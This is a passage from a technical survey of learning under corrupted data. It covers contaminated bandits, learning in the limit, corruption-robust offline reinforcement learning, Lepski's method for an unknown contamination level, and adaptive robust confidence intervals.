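Under Huber contamination, the attacker cannot concentrate its corruption in the early rounds. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) studies this case with unbounded outliers and assumes little about the clean rewards beyond a known, finite variance σ². One example is a beekeeper who compares mite treatments by counting dead mites by hand and sometimes miscounts badly. The paper's algorithm, HuberUCB, achieves regret of order log T if the gaps are large enough relative to ε.

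Their lower bound shows how contamination makes the problem harder. When an arm's gap is below 2σ but not too small, the number of times the learner must pull it depends on a reduced gap,

Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ.

Suppose Δ is 0.1 and σ is 1. At ε = 1%, the reduced gap is 0.079, and the learner needs about 1.6 times as many pulls as on clean data. At ε = 4%, the reduced gap is 0.016, and the learner needs about 40 times as many. Just below ε = 5%, the attacker can make the two arms indistinguishable.

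A very large gap does not remove the need for extra pulls either. On clean data, a single reward could be enough to recognise an arm that is far worse than the others, but with contamination that reward might be an outlier. For gaps above 2σ, the lower bound on the number of pulls depends only on ε and T. Over a million rounds, it is about 3 pulls for ε = 1% and 170 for ε = 40%.

For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, *CRIMED* gives an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound exactly as T grows, constant included. It works for any known ε below 1/2, even if the distribution of the outliers changes over time. Every suboptimal arm must have a gap larger than

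2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the Gaussian distribution function. This is about 0.025 for ε = 1%, 0.28 for ε = 10% and 1.9 for ε = 40%. A Huber attacker can hide the same distance between two Gaussian means in estimation, but in a bandit problem this only matters if two arms happen to be that close.

### Learning in the limit

In the settings so far, the clean data come from fixed distributions, so more samples mean more information. In *learning in the limit*, an opponent chooses the order of all the examples in an infinite stream, including the clean ones. The learner only has to be right from some point on, however late.

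Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, study a learner that has a possibly infinite list of languages, sees strings from an unknown one, and must eventually produce only new strings from that language. They prove that this is possible for every such list if and only if the contaminated share of the stream tends to zero. Sublinear corruption therefore doesn't prevent success here either, but a constant share can. For example, suppose an infinite set of strings is divided into 100 infinite blocks, and each of 100 languages omits a different block. A stream that takes strings from the blocks in rotation is 1% contaminated for each language. Any new string the learner produces is wrong for at least one language, so no learner can succeed for all 100.

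The threshold changes if the learner's output must also cover a positive share of the language. Mehrotra and colleagues show that success then cannot be guaranteed for every list if the number of contaminated examples is infinite, however rare they are. But if the opponent must present the strings in roughly a fixed order, such as from simple to complex, it is again enough for the contaminated share to tend to zero.

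Identifying the target exactly is even more fragile. In *identification in the limit*, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner must eventually name the correct hypothesis and never change its answer after that. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when each observation is a pair of examples with different labels and the learner is not told which one is positive. In a corrupt pair, both examples have the same label. The stream of pairs must include every positive example.

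Some classes of hypotheses tolerate any finite number C of corrupt pairs. Suppose each hypothesis labels every whole number positive except one, the hole. Every honest pair must contain the hole. For each number, the learner counts the pairs that do not contain it. This count never exceeds C for the hole but grows without limit for every other number, so the learner eventually finds the hole without knowing C.

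For any two hypotheses, the limit depends on how many examples have no pair that is clean under both. The attacker can choose which hypothesis each of these examples contradicts, so with a budget of C it can split 2C of them evenly, leaving C corrupt under each hypothesis. A learner that knows C can tell the two hypotheses apart exactly when there are at least 2C + 1 such examples.

If the number of corrupt pairs may grow without bound, however slowly, no class with two or more hypotheses is identifiable. Li and colleagues prove this by constructing one stream that fits two hypotheses. Suppose the hole is either 1 or 2, and at most log log n of the first n pairs may be corrupt. In almost every round, the opponent shows {1, 2}, which is honest in both cases. Occasionally it inserts {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and so on. If the hole is 1, the inserted pairs that contain 2 are corrupt, and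 if it is 2, those that contain 1 are corrupt. The limit allows the first insertion at round 16, the second at round 1,619 and the third at about round 530 million. Both hypotheses fit the stream forever, even though the corrupt share goes to zero extremely quickly.

This is consistent with the formula C/n, which assumes that clean samples keep adding information. Here nearly all of them repeat the same uninformative pair. Li and colleagues therefore compare corruption with the number of different positive examples that have appeared in clean pairs. In the class with one hole, the learner succeeds if, from some point on, this number always exceeds the number of corrupt pairs by more than one, even if both grow without bound. In the stream above, the difference keeps returning to exactly one.

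## How do the two measures compare when a policy is learned from a fixed dataset?

Unlike a bandit learner, a learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect more data about an action that corruption has made look bad. Its guarantee therefore depends heavily on how much data it already has about each situation.

### States, actions and coverage

Suppose a hospital has records of n patients who each stayed for H days. In offline reinforcement learning, each stay is an *episode* of H steps. Each step records the patient's *state* that day, the *action* (the treatment), the reward and the next day's state. The goal is to learn a policy with a high expected total reward over the stay.

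A standard method, *least-squares value iteration*, works backward. For the last day, it fits a regression that predicts the reward from the state and the action. For the day before, it predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, meaning the total reward that a good policy would still collect from there. The *Bellman operator* 𝒯 describes what this regression tries to learn. For any function g that assigns values to next states,

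(𝒯g)(s, a) = expected reward of action a in state s + expected g(next state).

In a linear model of dimension d, every state-action pair has d known features, and the expected rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. The simplest case is a table of d state-action pairs, each with its own feature.

Under *full coverage*, the data contain information about every direction in feature space, and ξ measures how much they contain about the least-covered direction. In the tabular case, ξ is the least-sampled state-action pair's share of the records, so it is at most 1/d. *Partial coverage* requires only enough data about what some good policy would do. Its measure is κ, which in the tabular case is the largest ratio of how often that policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If a good policy uses a treatment in some state on 20% of days and that combination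 appears on 2% of days in the data, κ is at least 10.

### A fixed fraction, concentrated on one pair

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues let the attacker replace a fraction ε of the recorded steps. The expected reward per step lies between 0 and 1, so an episode can be worth up to H. They prove that no learner can guarantee a suboptimality below order

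dHε,

even with unlimited data. The attack concentrates on the least-sampled pair. Take a table with d = 20 pairs and ε = 1%. Some pair B makes up at most 5% of the data.

1. In one possible environment, only a pair A ever pays. It gives a reward of 1 with probability 10%.
2. In another, A pays the same, but B gives a reward of 1 with probability 20%.
3. If the second environment is the true one, the attacker changes every 1 recorded for B into a 0. This alters about 20% of B's records, or 1% of the dataset.
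4. The data now look the same in both cases. A learner that chooses A loses 0.1 per step in the second environment, and one that chooses B loses 0.1 per step in the first. However it mixes the two, it loses at least 0.05 per step in one of them.

The proof arranges the states so that a policy can reach either pair within the first half of the episode and then repeat it until the end. The loss therefore adds up over a number of steps proportional to H.

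The error floor here grows with d, unlike the floor for estimating the mean of a Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues explain that the dataset must provide a separate estimate for each of d state-action pairs, and the attacker can concentrate all its corruption on one of them, which raises the contamination there from ε to dε. Once d reaches 1/ε, or 100 pairs at ε = 1%, the attacker can rewrite every record of the least-sampled pair.

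The algorithm splits the data at random into H parts, one for each stage of the backward calculation, and replaces least squares with a robust regression. With full coverage and reward noise no larger than H, the suboptimality that remains with unlimited data is at most of order H³ε/ξ. The best possible coverage has ξ of order 1/d, which gives a bound of order dH³ε. This bound matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H². It is useless if ε exceeds ξ, because the attacker can then rewrite all the data about the direction with the least coverage.

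Under partial coverage, the learner also has to be pessimistic. It subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each pair, with a larger penalty where the data are thin, so that it avoids actions that look good only because of a few bad records. The penalty contains ε, so the learner must know it. The remaining suboptimality is at most of order

dH²√(κε).

At ε = 1%, the square root turns 0.01 into 0.1, which is ten times larger. The square root arises because, without full coverage, robust regression controls only the average squared error of its predictions over the data. That average can be 0.01 when every prediction is off by 0.1.

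Zhang and colleagues did not show that the square root is necessary. They compared their penalty with an earlier one that is linear in ε. For a pair that makes up a share ν of a table, theirs is H√(ε/ν) and the earlier one is Hε/ν. At ε = 1%, a pair with 10% of the data gets penalties of 0.32H and 0.1H respectively, while a pair with 0.01% gets 10H and 100H. In a simulation with three features and a million samples, the linear penalty was close to the largest possible bias when coverage was good but grew rapidly as coverage worsened. Neither penalty was tight throughout, and Zhang and colleagues left the gap open.

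### A budget on the Bellman operator

Ye and colleagues use the Bellman operator to define their budget, which counts changes to the expected reward plus the value of the next state. Let 𝒯 be the clean Bellman operator and 𝒯ᵢ the one that describes episode i after corruption. At step h of episode i, the corruption is

c = (𝒯g − 𝒯ᵢg)(s, a),

where g assigns each next state a value between 0 and 1. The budget C limits the sum of |c| over all n episodes and H steps. Suppose the attacker lowers a patient's expected reward on one day by 0.05 and also makes worse states likelier the next day, so that the expected value of the next state falls from 0.60 to 0.50. This uses 0.15 of the budget.

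Ye and colleagues use the confidence weights of He and colleagues, wᵢ = min{1, α/bᵢ}, where the bonus bᵢ is larger when the data contain less information about cases like observation i. A bandit learner can set these weights one round at a time, but in a finished dataset each bonus depends on all the weights, and each weight depends on its bonus. Ye and colleagues therefore start with every weight at 1, compute the bonuses, update the weights, and repeat until no weight falls by more than half in one pass. Lower weights mean less information and so larger bonuses, which means the weights can only fall. Since they cannot fall below a fixed positive limit, the procedure must converge.

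For example, suppose 100 records concern a rare treatment with its own feature, and α = 0.02. Their bonus is about 1/√100 = 0.1, so the first pass lowers their weight to 0.2. They then count as 20 records, the bonus rises to 0.22, and the second pass lowers the weight to 0.09. The third pass lowers it to 0.06, and the procedure stops. Further passes would approach 0.04, but Ye and colleagues prove that weights within a factor of two of the ideal condition are good enough. A common treatment with 10,000 records has a bonus of 0.01 and keeps its full weight.

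The learner then proceeds backward and pessimistically, much as in the fixed-fraction algorithm. It must know C to set α. In this paper the total reward of an episode is at most 1, and for a linear model with good coverage the suboptimality is at most of order

d^1.5·H/√n + dC/n,

ignoring logarithms. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order dC/n, which holds even if the learner knows C and the data cover everything well. They adapted it from the attack on the least-sampled pair.

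### The same units

Allowing 1 unit of corruption per altered step gives C = εnH, which turns the corruption term dC/n into dHε. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound has the same form, but their model allows a total reward of up to H per episode instead of 1. The table divides their bounds by H so that every result is a share of the largest possible total reward. The example uses d = H = 10, κ = 4, ten million episodes and ε = 0.001%, which is 1,000 altered steps out of 100 million. Constants, logarithms and sampling error are left out.

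| Result | As published | Share of the largest total reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction, lower bound | dHε | dε | 0.0001 |
| Fraction, full coverage | dH³ε | dH²ε | 0.01 |
| Fraction, partial coverage | dH²√(κε) | dH√(κε) | 0.63 |
| Budget, full coverage | dC/n | dHε | 0.001 |

The last row applies to a fixed-fraction attacker only under the conditions that keep the attacker within the budget, such as bounded rewards and no changes to the recorded states and actions.

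The upper and lower bounds match in terms of C, but in terms of ε they differ by a factor of H, with an upper bound of 0.001 and a lower bound of 0.0001. The attacker in Ye and colleagues' lower bound changes rewards of size 1/H, so each alteration uses only 1/H of a unit of C. With 1,000 alterations, it can use only 100 units and forces a loss of 0.0001.

### Where the improvement comes from

Ye and colleagues describe the earlier fixed-fraction result as a bound of order d√(C/n), which their dC/n improves on. The earlier expression is the partial-coverage bound with ε = C/(nH) substituted and κ and H left out. The two papers differ in how they measure corruption, which regression they use and what coverage they assume, so the comparison alone does not show which difference removed the square root.

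Substituting C/(nH) for ε does not remove the square root. Ye and colleagues also get a square root when they analyse ordinary least squares under their own budget. Corruption can add an amount of order C to the squared error of the fit, so the uncertainty of the estimate grows like √C and the suboptimality contains a term of order √(C/n).

Weighting does remove it under the same budget, even if the data cover only the best policy. The corruption term becomes κ_w·C/n, where κ_w measures the learner's uncertainty, given the weighted data, about the states and actions of the best policy. However, the weights depend on C, and lowering a weight discards information along with corruption. κ_w can therefore increase with C, in which case the corruption term may grow faster than linearly in C.

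Ye and colleagues can replace κ_w with d only under a stronger assumption, that any two candidate value functions that differ somewhere also differ noticeably, on average, on the data. In a linear model, this amounts to full coverage with ξ of order 1/d. Zhang and colleagues' bound was already linear in ε under that condition. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists the two papers' results under uniform coverage as having the same order.

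With full coverage, a linear model doesn't even need the weights. Let C_h be the corruption at stage h.

1. The n records at that stage contain information of order at least n/d about every direction.
2. Changing one regression target by c therefore moves the estimated coefficients by at most about |c|·d/n.
3. All the corruption at the stage moves them by at most d·C_h/n, and no prediction moves further than that, because the features have length at most 1.
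4. Adding up the H stages gives dC/n.

This is consistent with the proof by Ye and colleagues that, under full coverage, every weight equals 1 as long as C is at most about H√(dn), which is 100,000 in the example above. At that value of C, the corruption term dC/n and the sampling error are both 0.1.

The remaining difference under full coverage is the factor of H between 0.01 and 0.001 in the table, which seems to come from how Zhang and colleagues' proof counts altered steps. The proof allows for all the altered steps falling into each of the H parts of the data, although they can't all be in every part at once. A budget summed over stages rules this out automatically, but a proof for the fixed-fraction model could also rule it out, since a random split gives each part roughly its share of the altered steps. The main advances of the 2023 paper are therefore the weighting under partial coverage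 and the extension to nonlinear models.

### The experiments of 2023

Ye and colleagues also tested a practical version of their method on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Ten neural networks estimated the value of each action, and the method gave less weight to records on which they disagreed. It computed the weights in a single pass. The main baseline, MSG, was the same algorithm without these weights.

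Two of the four types of attack replaced rewards or next states with random values or added random noise to them. The other two were designed to do harm, by reversing and enlarging rewards or by moving next states towards ones that a trained model rated as bad. Over the twelve combinations of robot and attack, the average return was 2,212.8 with weights and 1,083.6 without. Two other methods scored 630.0 and 607.1.

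The weighted method beat MSG in all twelve cases, but the margins varied widely. Against harmful changes to HalfCheetah's next states, it scored 4,144 and MSG scored −87. Against random changes to Walker2d's next states, the scores were 2,279 and 2,123. Two of HalfCheetah's four cases account for more than half of the total gain. In one of those two, the attack with random rewards, a third method without these weights did as well as the weighted method.

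These experiments provide little evidence for choosing between ε and C, because every attack limited both the number of changes and their size. Each attack altered 10% to 30% of the records by up to a set amount, and Ye and colleagues calculated C as the number of altered records times that amount. They did not test small changes to every record, which are possible under a budget but not under a small fraction. They also tuned the strength of the weighting separately for each robot and attack instead of computing α from C.

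In experiments that varied the share of altered records, corrupted next states reduced performance more than corrupted rewards did, even though the calculated C was smaller. The calculated C is therefore a poor predictor of harm across different types of attack. This does not contradict the theory, because the calculation only approximates the change in the Bellman operator.

### Sparse models and repaired datasets

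All these bounds grow with d, which makes them useless for models with more features than episodes. Tran and colleagues assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, but the learner does not know which. Their attacker can corrupt a fraction ε of whole episodes, which differs from the fraction of steps corrupted. If every episode has ten steps, altering one step in each of 10% of the episodes corrupts 1% of the steps but 10% of the episodes.

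Under partial coverage, their bound is of order

H³√(sκε),

with s in place of d, apart from logarithms. The method behind it needs a regression that is too slow to compute in general. With a faster regression, √ε becomes ε^(1/4), or 0.32 instead of 0.1 at ε = 1%, and another step of the algorithm still has no known efficient solution. Under full coverage their bound contains √ε, where earlier work has ε, but they suspect that better sparse regression would improve it.

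Tran and colleagues also found that pessimism about every state-action pair, which worked in the earlier papers, fails here. Because the relevant features are unknown, the penalty at every pair must account for the worst set of up to 2s features, which makes the penalties so large that the guarantee is useless. They instead fix a policy, find the lowest value at the starting state that is consistent with the data, improve the policy, and repeat. The estimate then has to be pessimistic only about that policy's total reward.

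The fixed-fraction model is still used for other problems. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the robust regression guarantee from Zhang and colleagues' work to settings with several agents.

Another approach tries to repair the data before learning starts. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *ADG* that deleting the corrupted records is often not enough, even when the learner knows which ones they are. Deletion breaks up the sequences of steps, and the loss is worst in small datasets. Their method trains a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise, to recognise corrupted records. It trains a second diffusion model on the records that appear clean and uses it to correct the others. Any offline learning algorithm can then use the repaired dataset.

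In the main tests, the attacker altered 30% of the records by a limited amount. With random noise in the states, repair raised the average score of a standard algorithm, IQL, from 24.9 to 37.4 over twelve tasks. The score of RDT, an algorithm designed for corrupted data, rose from 51.9 to 57.8. Across all the tests with harmful rather than random changes, repair improved scores by about 24% on average.

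This kind of repair relies on corrupted records looking different from clean ones. The attack used to prove the dHε lower bound avoids this by making the altered dataset look exactly like a clean one from another environment.

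## Can an estimator cope without knowing how much of its data is corrupted?

The offline policy learners above take ε or C as an input, and in general no agnostic learner can replace them. Estimating a mean from a fixed dataset is easier. An estimator that isn't given ε can usually come within a constant factor of the accuracy it would have with it. However, it often cannot provide a measure of how accurate its estimate is.

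### Why estimators ask for ε

The median of one-dimensional data can be computed without knowing the corrupted fraction ε, and its error is of order n^(−1/2) + ε whatever ε is. Fast methods for high dimensions usually do need ε. Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, take a weighted average of the samples. Outliers grouped on one side increase the variance in that direction, so the algorithm repeatedly chooses weights that minimize the largest excess variance in any direction. It uses ε to cap each weight at 1/(n(1 − ε)), which lets it discard at most εn samples.

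Setting ε too low can ruin an estimate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings are outliers at 1,000,000. The learner assumes ε = 0.5%, so it discards the 50 highest and 50 lowest readings before averaging. The remaining 50 outliers shift the average by about 5,000.

Setting the assumed corruption fraction ε too high keeps the guarantee valid but weakens it. For a Gaussian mean in high dimensions, the corruption error of fast methods is of order ε√log(1/ε). If the true fraction is 1% and the learner assumes 20%, the error bound rises from about 0.02 to 0.25, ignoring constants. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) note in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* that a large value reduces accuracy, while one that is too small may invalidate the result.

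The learner cannot get around the problem by measuring ε first. Luo and Gao (2024) point out in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* that the data do not determine ε when the outliers can have any distribution. For example, if 5% of the samples are outliers that happen to follow the clean distribution, the dataset looks exactly like a clean one.

### Lepski's method

In the early 1990s, the statistician Oleg Lepski developed a way around this problem for estimating signals in noise. Dalalyan and Minasyan use it to estimate the mean of a Gaussian as follows.

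1. Choose a grid of values for ε, each a fixed fraction of the one before. The grid starts at the largest value the estimator tolerates, about 28% for theirs, and ends near √(d/n), where sampling error takes over.
2. Run the estimator once for each value.
3. Draw a ball around each estimate. Its radius R(ε) is the error that the estimator guarantees if the true fraction is at most ε.
4. Go down the grid from the largest value for as long as all the balls so far have a point in common. Return the estimate at the last value where they do.

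In one dimension the balls are intervals. Suppose the true mean is 5.00, the true fraction of corrupted data is 3%, and the estimator guarantees an error of at most R(ε) = 0.01 + 2ε.

| Assumed ε | Estimate | Radius | Interval | Points shared with all rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5.10 | 0.33 | 4.77 to 5.43 | 4.77 to 5.43 |
| 8% | 5.06 | 0.17 | 4.89 to 5.23 | 4.89 to 5.23 |
| 4% | 5.04 | 0.09 | 4.95 to 5.13 | 4.95 to 5.13 |
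| 2% | 5.15 | 0.05 | 5.10 to 5.20 | 5.10 to 5.13 |
| 1% | 5.60 | 0.03 | 5.57 to 5.63 | None |

The method returns 5.15, the estimate for ε = 2%. This value of ε is too low, and its interval does not contain the true mean, but the error is only 0.15. The method avoids the bad estimate at 1% because that estimate is inconsistent with the others.

The error can never be much larger than it would be with the right ε. Let ε* be the smallest grid value that is at least the true fraction, which is 4% here, and let ε̂ be the value the method chooses.

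1. With high probability, every ball for ε* or a larger value contains the true mean. These balls therefore have a point in common, so the method gets at least as far down as ε*, and ε̂ ≤ ε*.
2. The balls for ε̂ and ε* have a point in common, so the two estimates are at most R(ε̂) + R(ε*) apart.
3. The estimate for ε* is within R(ε*) of the true mean.
4. The error is therefore at most R(ε̂) + 2R(ε*). Since R grows with ε, this is at most 3R(ε*).

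In the example, step 4 gives a bound of 0.05 + 2 · 0.09 = 0.23. With d = 100, a million samples and a grid that halves each time, the search takes about seven runs. For the Gaussian mean, Dalalyan and Minasyan obtain an error of order √(d/n) + ε√(log(1/ε)) knowing only that ε is below about 28%.

When contamination is rare enough, Dalalyan and Minasyan's original estimator is asymptotically as accurate as the sample mean on clean data, constant included. The adaptive version loses this property because of the factor of 3. The method also needs a numerical value for the radius, and the theorem behind it contains a constant that they do not compute.

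### Converting other estimators

Jain and colleagues show that the same argument works for any estimator whose error bound is a known, increasing function of the assumed ε. The estimator can use any method and estimate any quantity, as long as a distance is defined between possible answers.

They also reduce the factor from 3 to 2 by returning any point the balls share, instead of the centre of the last one. This point and the true value both lie in the ball for ε*, so they are at most 2R(ε*) apart. In the example, the method would return a value between 5.10 and 5.13. When the overlap is hard to compute, the learner can compare the estimates in pairs and still get a factor of 3.

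No rule based only on the estimates and their radii can guarantee an error below twice the radius for the true ε. Suppose the estimate for a large ε is 0 with a radius of 1, and the estimate for a tiny ε is 1 with a radius close to 0. If the data are almost clean, the true value is about 1, so the learner must answer about 1. But if the data are heavily corrupted, the true value could be −1, and that answer would be off by about twice the radius.

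A finer grid brings ε* closer to the true fraction but takes more runs. Going from 50% down to 0.01% takes about 13 runs when halving the value each time, and about 90 when dividing it by 1.1.

The conversion can fail when a second quantity, such as the standard deviation σ of the clean data, is also unknown. Suppose the learner wants an error of order σ√ε, the usual rate for data with bounded variance, and observes 0 in 90% of samples and 10 in the rest. The clean data could always be 0, with 10% contamination, so that σ = 0 and the mean is 0. The data could also be entirely clean, so that ε = 0 and the mean is 1. The target error σ√ε is zero in both cases, but any estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Knowing either ε or σ would be enough to achieve the target.

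In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) adapt the conversion to learning a whole distribution, with error measured in total variation distance. Suppose that for every known ε, some learner has error at most kε plus a term that vanishes with more data. Then a single learner can achieve error 3kε plus a vanishing term without knowing ε. It runs the learners for different values of ε on separate parts of the data, then uses another part to choose among their answers. The choice is made by a standard selection rule whose error is at most about three times the best candidate's.

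Their paper also shows that knowing ε does not always help. For any factor k, there is a family of distributions that a learner can learn from clean data, but not to within kε once an attacker can delete a small share ε of the probability, even if the learner knows ε.

### A good estimate without a certificate

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value in at least 95% of datasets. If the learner knows ε, it can turn an error bound into an interval. For Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, Luo and Gao give the interval

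median ± 2.57 · (1.36/√n + ε).

Lepski's method doesn't provide such an interval, because it guarantees an error of at most 3R(ε*) and the learner doesn't know ε*. In the example, the method selected 2%, and the interval for 2% missed the true mean.

Luo and Gao ask how short an interval can be if it must be valid for every ε up to 5% and every choice of outliers. Under Huber contamination, the best possible length is of order

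1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

For a million samples and ε = 1%, this width is 0.74, ignoring constants, while n^(−1/2) + ε is 0.011. More data narrow the interval very little. To halve it on clean data, a learner that knows the data are clean needs 4n samples instead of n, while one that does not know needs n⁴, or 10²⁴ instead of a million.

With the constants that Luo and Gao give, the 95% interval for known ε has length 0.058, while the upper bound on the length of their adaptive interval is 1.76. A learner that knows only that ε is at most 5% could instead use 5% in the formula for known ε, which gives a length of 0.26. More data would barely shorten this interval, but the bound for the adaptive interval falls below 0.26 only when n exceeds about 10¹⁰⁰, even on clean data. At realistic sample sizes, a low and credible upper limit on ε is therefore more useful than the adaptive interval. If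 the learner knows that ε is at most 1/√n, or 0.1% for a million samples, not knowing its exact value does not change the order of the interval's length.

### Why clean data do not prove that they are clean

The lower bound on the length comes from two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. In one, the data are clean and Gaussian with mean 0. In the other, the clean mean is r, and 5% of the samples are outliers.

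1. Let φ be the standard Gaussian density. To make the second situation look like the first, the outliers must fill the gap between φ(x) and 0.95 · φ(x − r).
2. This works only where the gap is positive, which is up to about x = 0.051/r. Further to the right, the clean samples alone are already too numerous, and a Huber attacker can add samples but not remove them.
3. For r = 0.01, the mismatch begins at about 5.1. A million samples from a standard Gaussian usually include none above that, so the learner cannot detect the difference.
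4. A valid interval must contain 0 in at least 95% of datasets in the first situation, and 0.01 in about as many in the second. Since the datasets look the same, it must contain both values in about 90% of them, which makes it at least 0.01 long.

If the learner knows that a million samples are clean, the standard interval has length 0.004. As n grows, the largest sample grows like √log n, so r has to shrink only like 1/√log n for the mismatch to go undetected.

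The same two situations do not harm estimation. A learner that answers 0 is almost exactly right if the data are clean and off by 0.01 if 5% are outliers, which is well below the error floor for ε = 5%. One answer is therefore good enough for both, but an interval short enough for clean data is invalid when 5% are outliers.

Luo and Gao's adaptive interval depends on the attacker being unable to remove samples. For example, at least 95% of the data are clean, and about 16% of clean samples lie more than 1 below the true mean, so at least about 15% of all samples lie there, wherever the outliers are. The value that cuts off the lowest 4.6% of the data must therefore be at least 1 below the true mean, and adding 1 to it gives a valid lower limit. The method computes many such limits on both sides, moving further into the tails, and keeps the tightest. Limits far out in the tails are tighter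 but useful only when there are few outliers.

### When the interval does not shrink at all

Small changes to the assumptions remove even this slow improvement. Laplace data have heavier tails than Gaussian data, so the gap that the outliers must fill stays positive everywhere for r up to about 0.051. If ε might be 5%, no amount of clean Laplace data can justify an interval shorter than that.

The table gives the order of the best possible length for clean data with σ = 1, from Luo and Gao's results.

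| Clean data and attack | ε known | ε unknown, at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ known, outliers added | n^(−1/2) + ε | 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε) |
| Gaussian, σ unknown, outliers added | n^(−1/2) + ε | Constant |
| Gaussian, σ known, outliers added and clean samples removed | n^(−1/2) + ε | Constant |
| Laplace, outliers added | n^(−1/2) + ε | Constant |

An unknown σ helps the attacker because a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.99 has thinner tails than one with a standard deviation of 1. If σ might be 0.99, the tails no longer contain too many clean samples, so the attacker can hide a shift completely.

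Later work studies other kinds of data and weaker attackers. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds that when ε is unknown, an error bound for a proportion, such as the share of defective parts, likewise does not yield a valid interval. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) lets outliers have any mean but assumes that every sample has the same Gaussian measurement noise. Not knowing ε still lengthens the interval, although it does not worsen the rate of estimation. If the noise level σ is also unknown, no adaptive interval can be shorter than order σn^(−1/8), or about 0.18σ for a million samples. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) studies the same kind of outliers in many dimensions and uses Lepski's method to estimate the mean when ε is unknown and may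 be close to 1/2.

*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* gives a confidence interval for a single linear regression coefficient that can be computed without knowing ε. It assumes that the attacker can corrupt only the noise and does so without regard to the covariates.

### High dimensions

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extended the Gaussian result to d dimensions, where the interval becomes a region. At a fixed confidence level, its best possible diameter is of order

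1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

The region that achieves this consists of all points that satisfy the one-dimensional limits along every direction. Computing it takes time exponential in d.

They also give evidence that no fast method exists. Their lower bound covers *statistical query* algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data but not individual samples. To reach a diameter of order 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them takes about d^m samples, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Halving the diameter requires quadrupling m, so with d = 100, going from m = 4 to m = 16 raises d^m from 10⁸ to 10³².

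Diakonikolas and colleagues match this tradeoff with an algorithm that starts from a robust estimate of the mean. It looks for the smallest share of the data it must discount to make the averages of the rest, such as those of squares and cubes, match those of a Gaussian centred on the estimate. The region is smaller when this share is smaller and when more averages match. The constants make the algorithm impractical, because a radius of 1 would require matching averages of powers up to about 121. Estimating the mean without ε, by contrast, takes only polynomial time and is statistically essentially as good as estimating it with ε.

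### A count budget on a fixed dataset

The results on estimation carry over directly to a count budget. Dalalyan and Minasyan let the attacker see the clean data and alter at most εn samples, which is a count budget of C = εn. The learner can therefore use a grid of values for C and, without knowing the true one, achieve an error of order

√(d/n) + (C/n)·√log(n/C).

For d = 100, a million samples and C = 1,000, the sampling error term is 0.01 and the corruption term is about 0.003, so corruption matters less than sampling error. *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) also works with an unknown number of outliers. Its estimator splits the data into blocks, gives less weight to blocks with a large spread, and uses the data to choose the number of blocks.

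The adaptive interval for Huber contamination does not work against an attacker who replaces samples, because replacement also removes clean ones. By replacing 50,000 of a million samples, the attacker can make Gaussian data with mean 0.12 look like clean data with mean 0. If the learner cannot rule out that many replacements, no valid interval can be shorter than about 0.12, even if no samples were replaced.

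A small upper limit on the number of corrupt samples makes certification much easier. If at most 1,000 of the million samples can be corrupt, the formula for known ε gives an interval of length 0.012, compared with 0.007 for data the learner knows to be clean. If the limit stays at 1,000 as the dataset grows, the interval shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n.

Lepski's method could also handle an unknown magnitude budget C, given an estimator whose error bound increases with C. But the method runs the estimator many times on the same data. A learner that chooses actions cannot do this, because each choice changes the data it collects.

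## Can a decision-maker cope without knowing the corruption level?

A learner that takes actions cannot use Lepski's method, and whether it can manage without knowing C depends mostly on what the attacker sees. Under weak corruption, learners can adapt to an unknown C with little loss in performance. Under strong corruption, a learner that is near-optimal on clean data can withstand a total corruption of about √T but not much more. A learner restricted to a fixed dataset cannot in general adapt to an unknown C unless the data cover every action well.

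### Weak corruption: running several guesses at once

For bandits with separate arms, the algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues and of Gupta, Koren and Talwar already work without knowing the corruption level C. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives a general method, COBE, that also covers linear bandits and reinforcement learning. COBE runs several copies of an algorithm that needs an upper limit on the corruption, each with a different guess at that limit.

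1. The guesses are powers of two, starting near √T: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, up to about a million. Lower guesses would not improve the worst case, since regret can reach order √T even on clean data.
2. In each round, the learner draws one copy at random and lets it choose the action. The probabilities are about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so copies with high guesses rarely act. Only the copy that acted learns from the reward.
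3. As in the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, a copy that acts with probability q meets only about a share q of the corruption. It needs to withstand only q times its guess, which is about 512 for every copy.
4. The learner divides each copy's total reward by q to estimate what the copy would have earned by acting in every round. If a copy falls behind one with a higher guess by more than its regret guarantee and chance can explain, the lowest guess must be too low. The learner drops that guess and restarts with the others.

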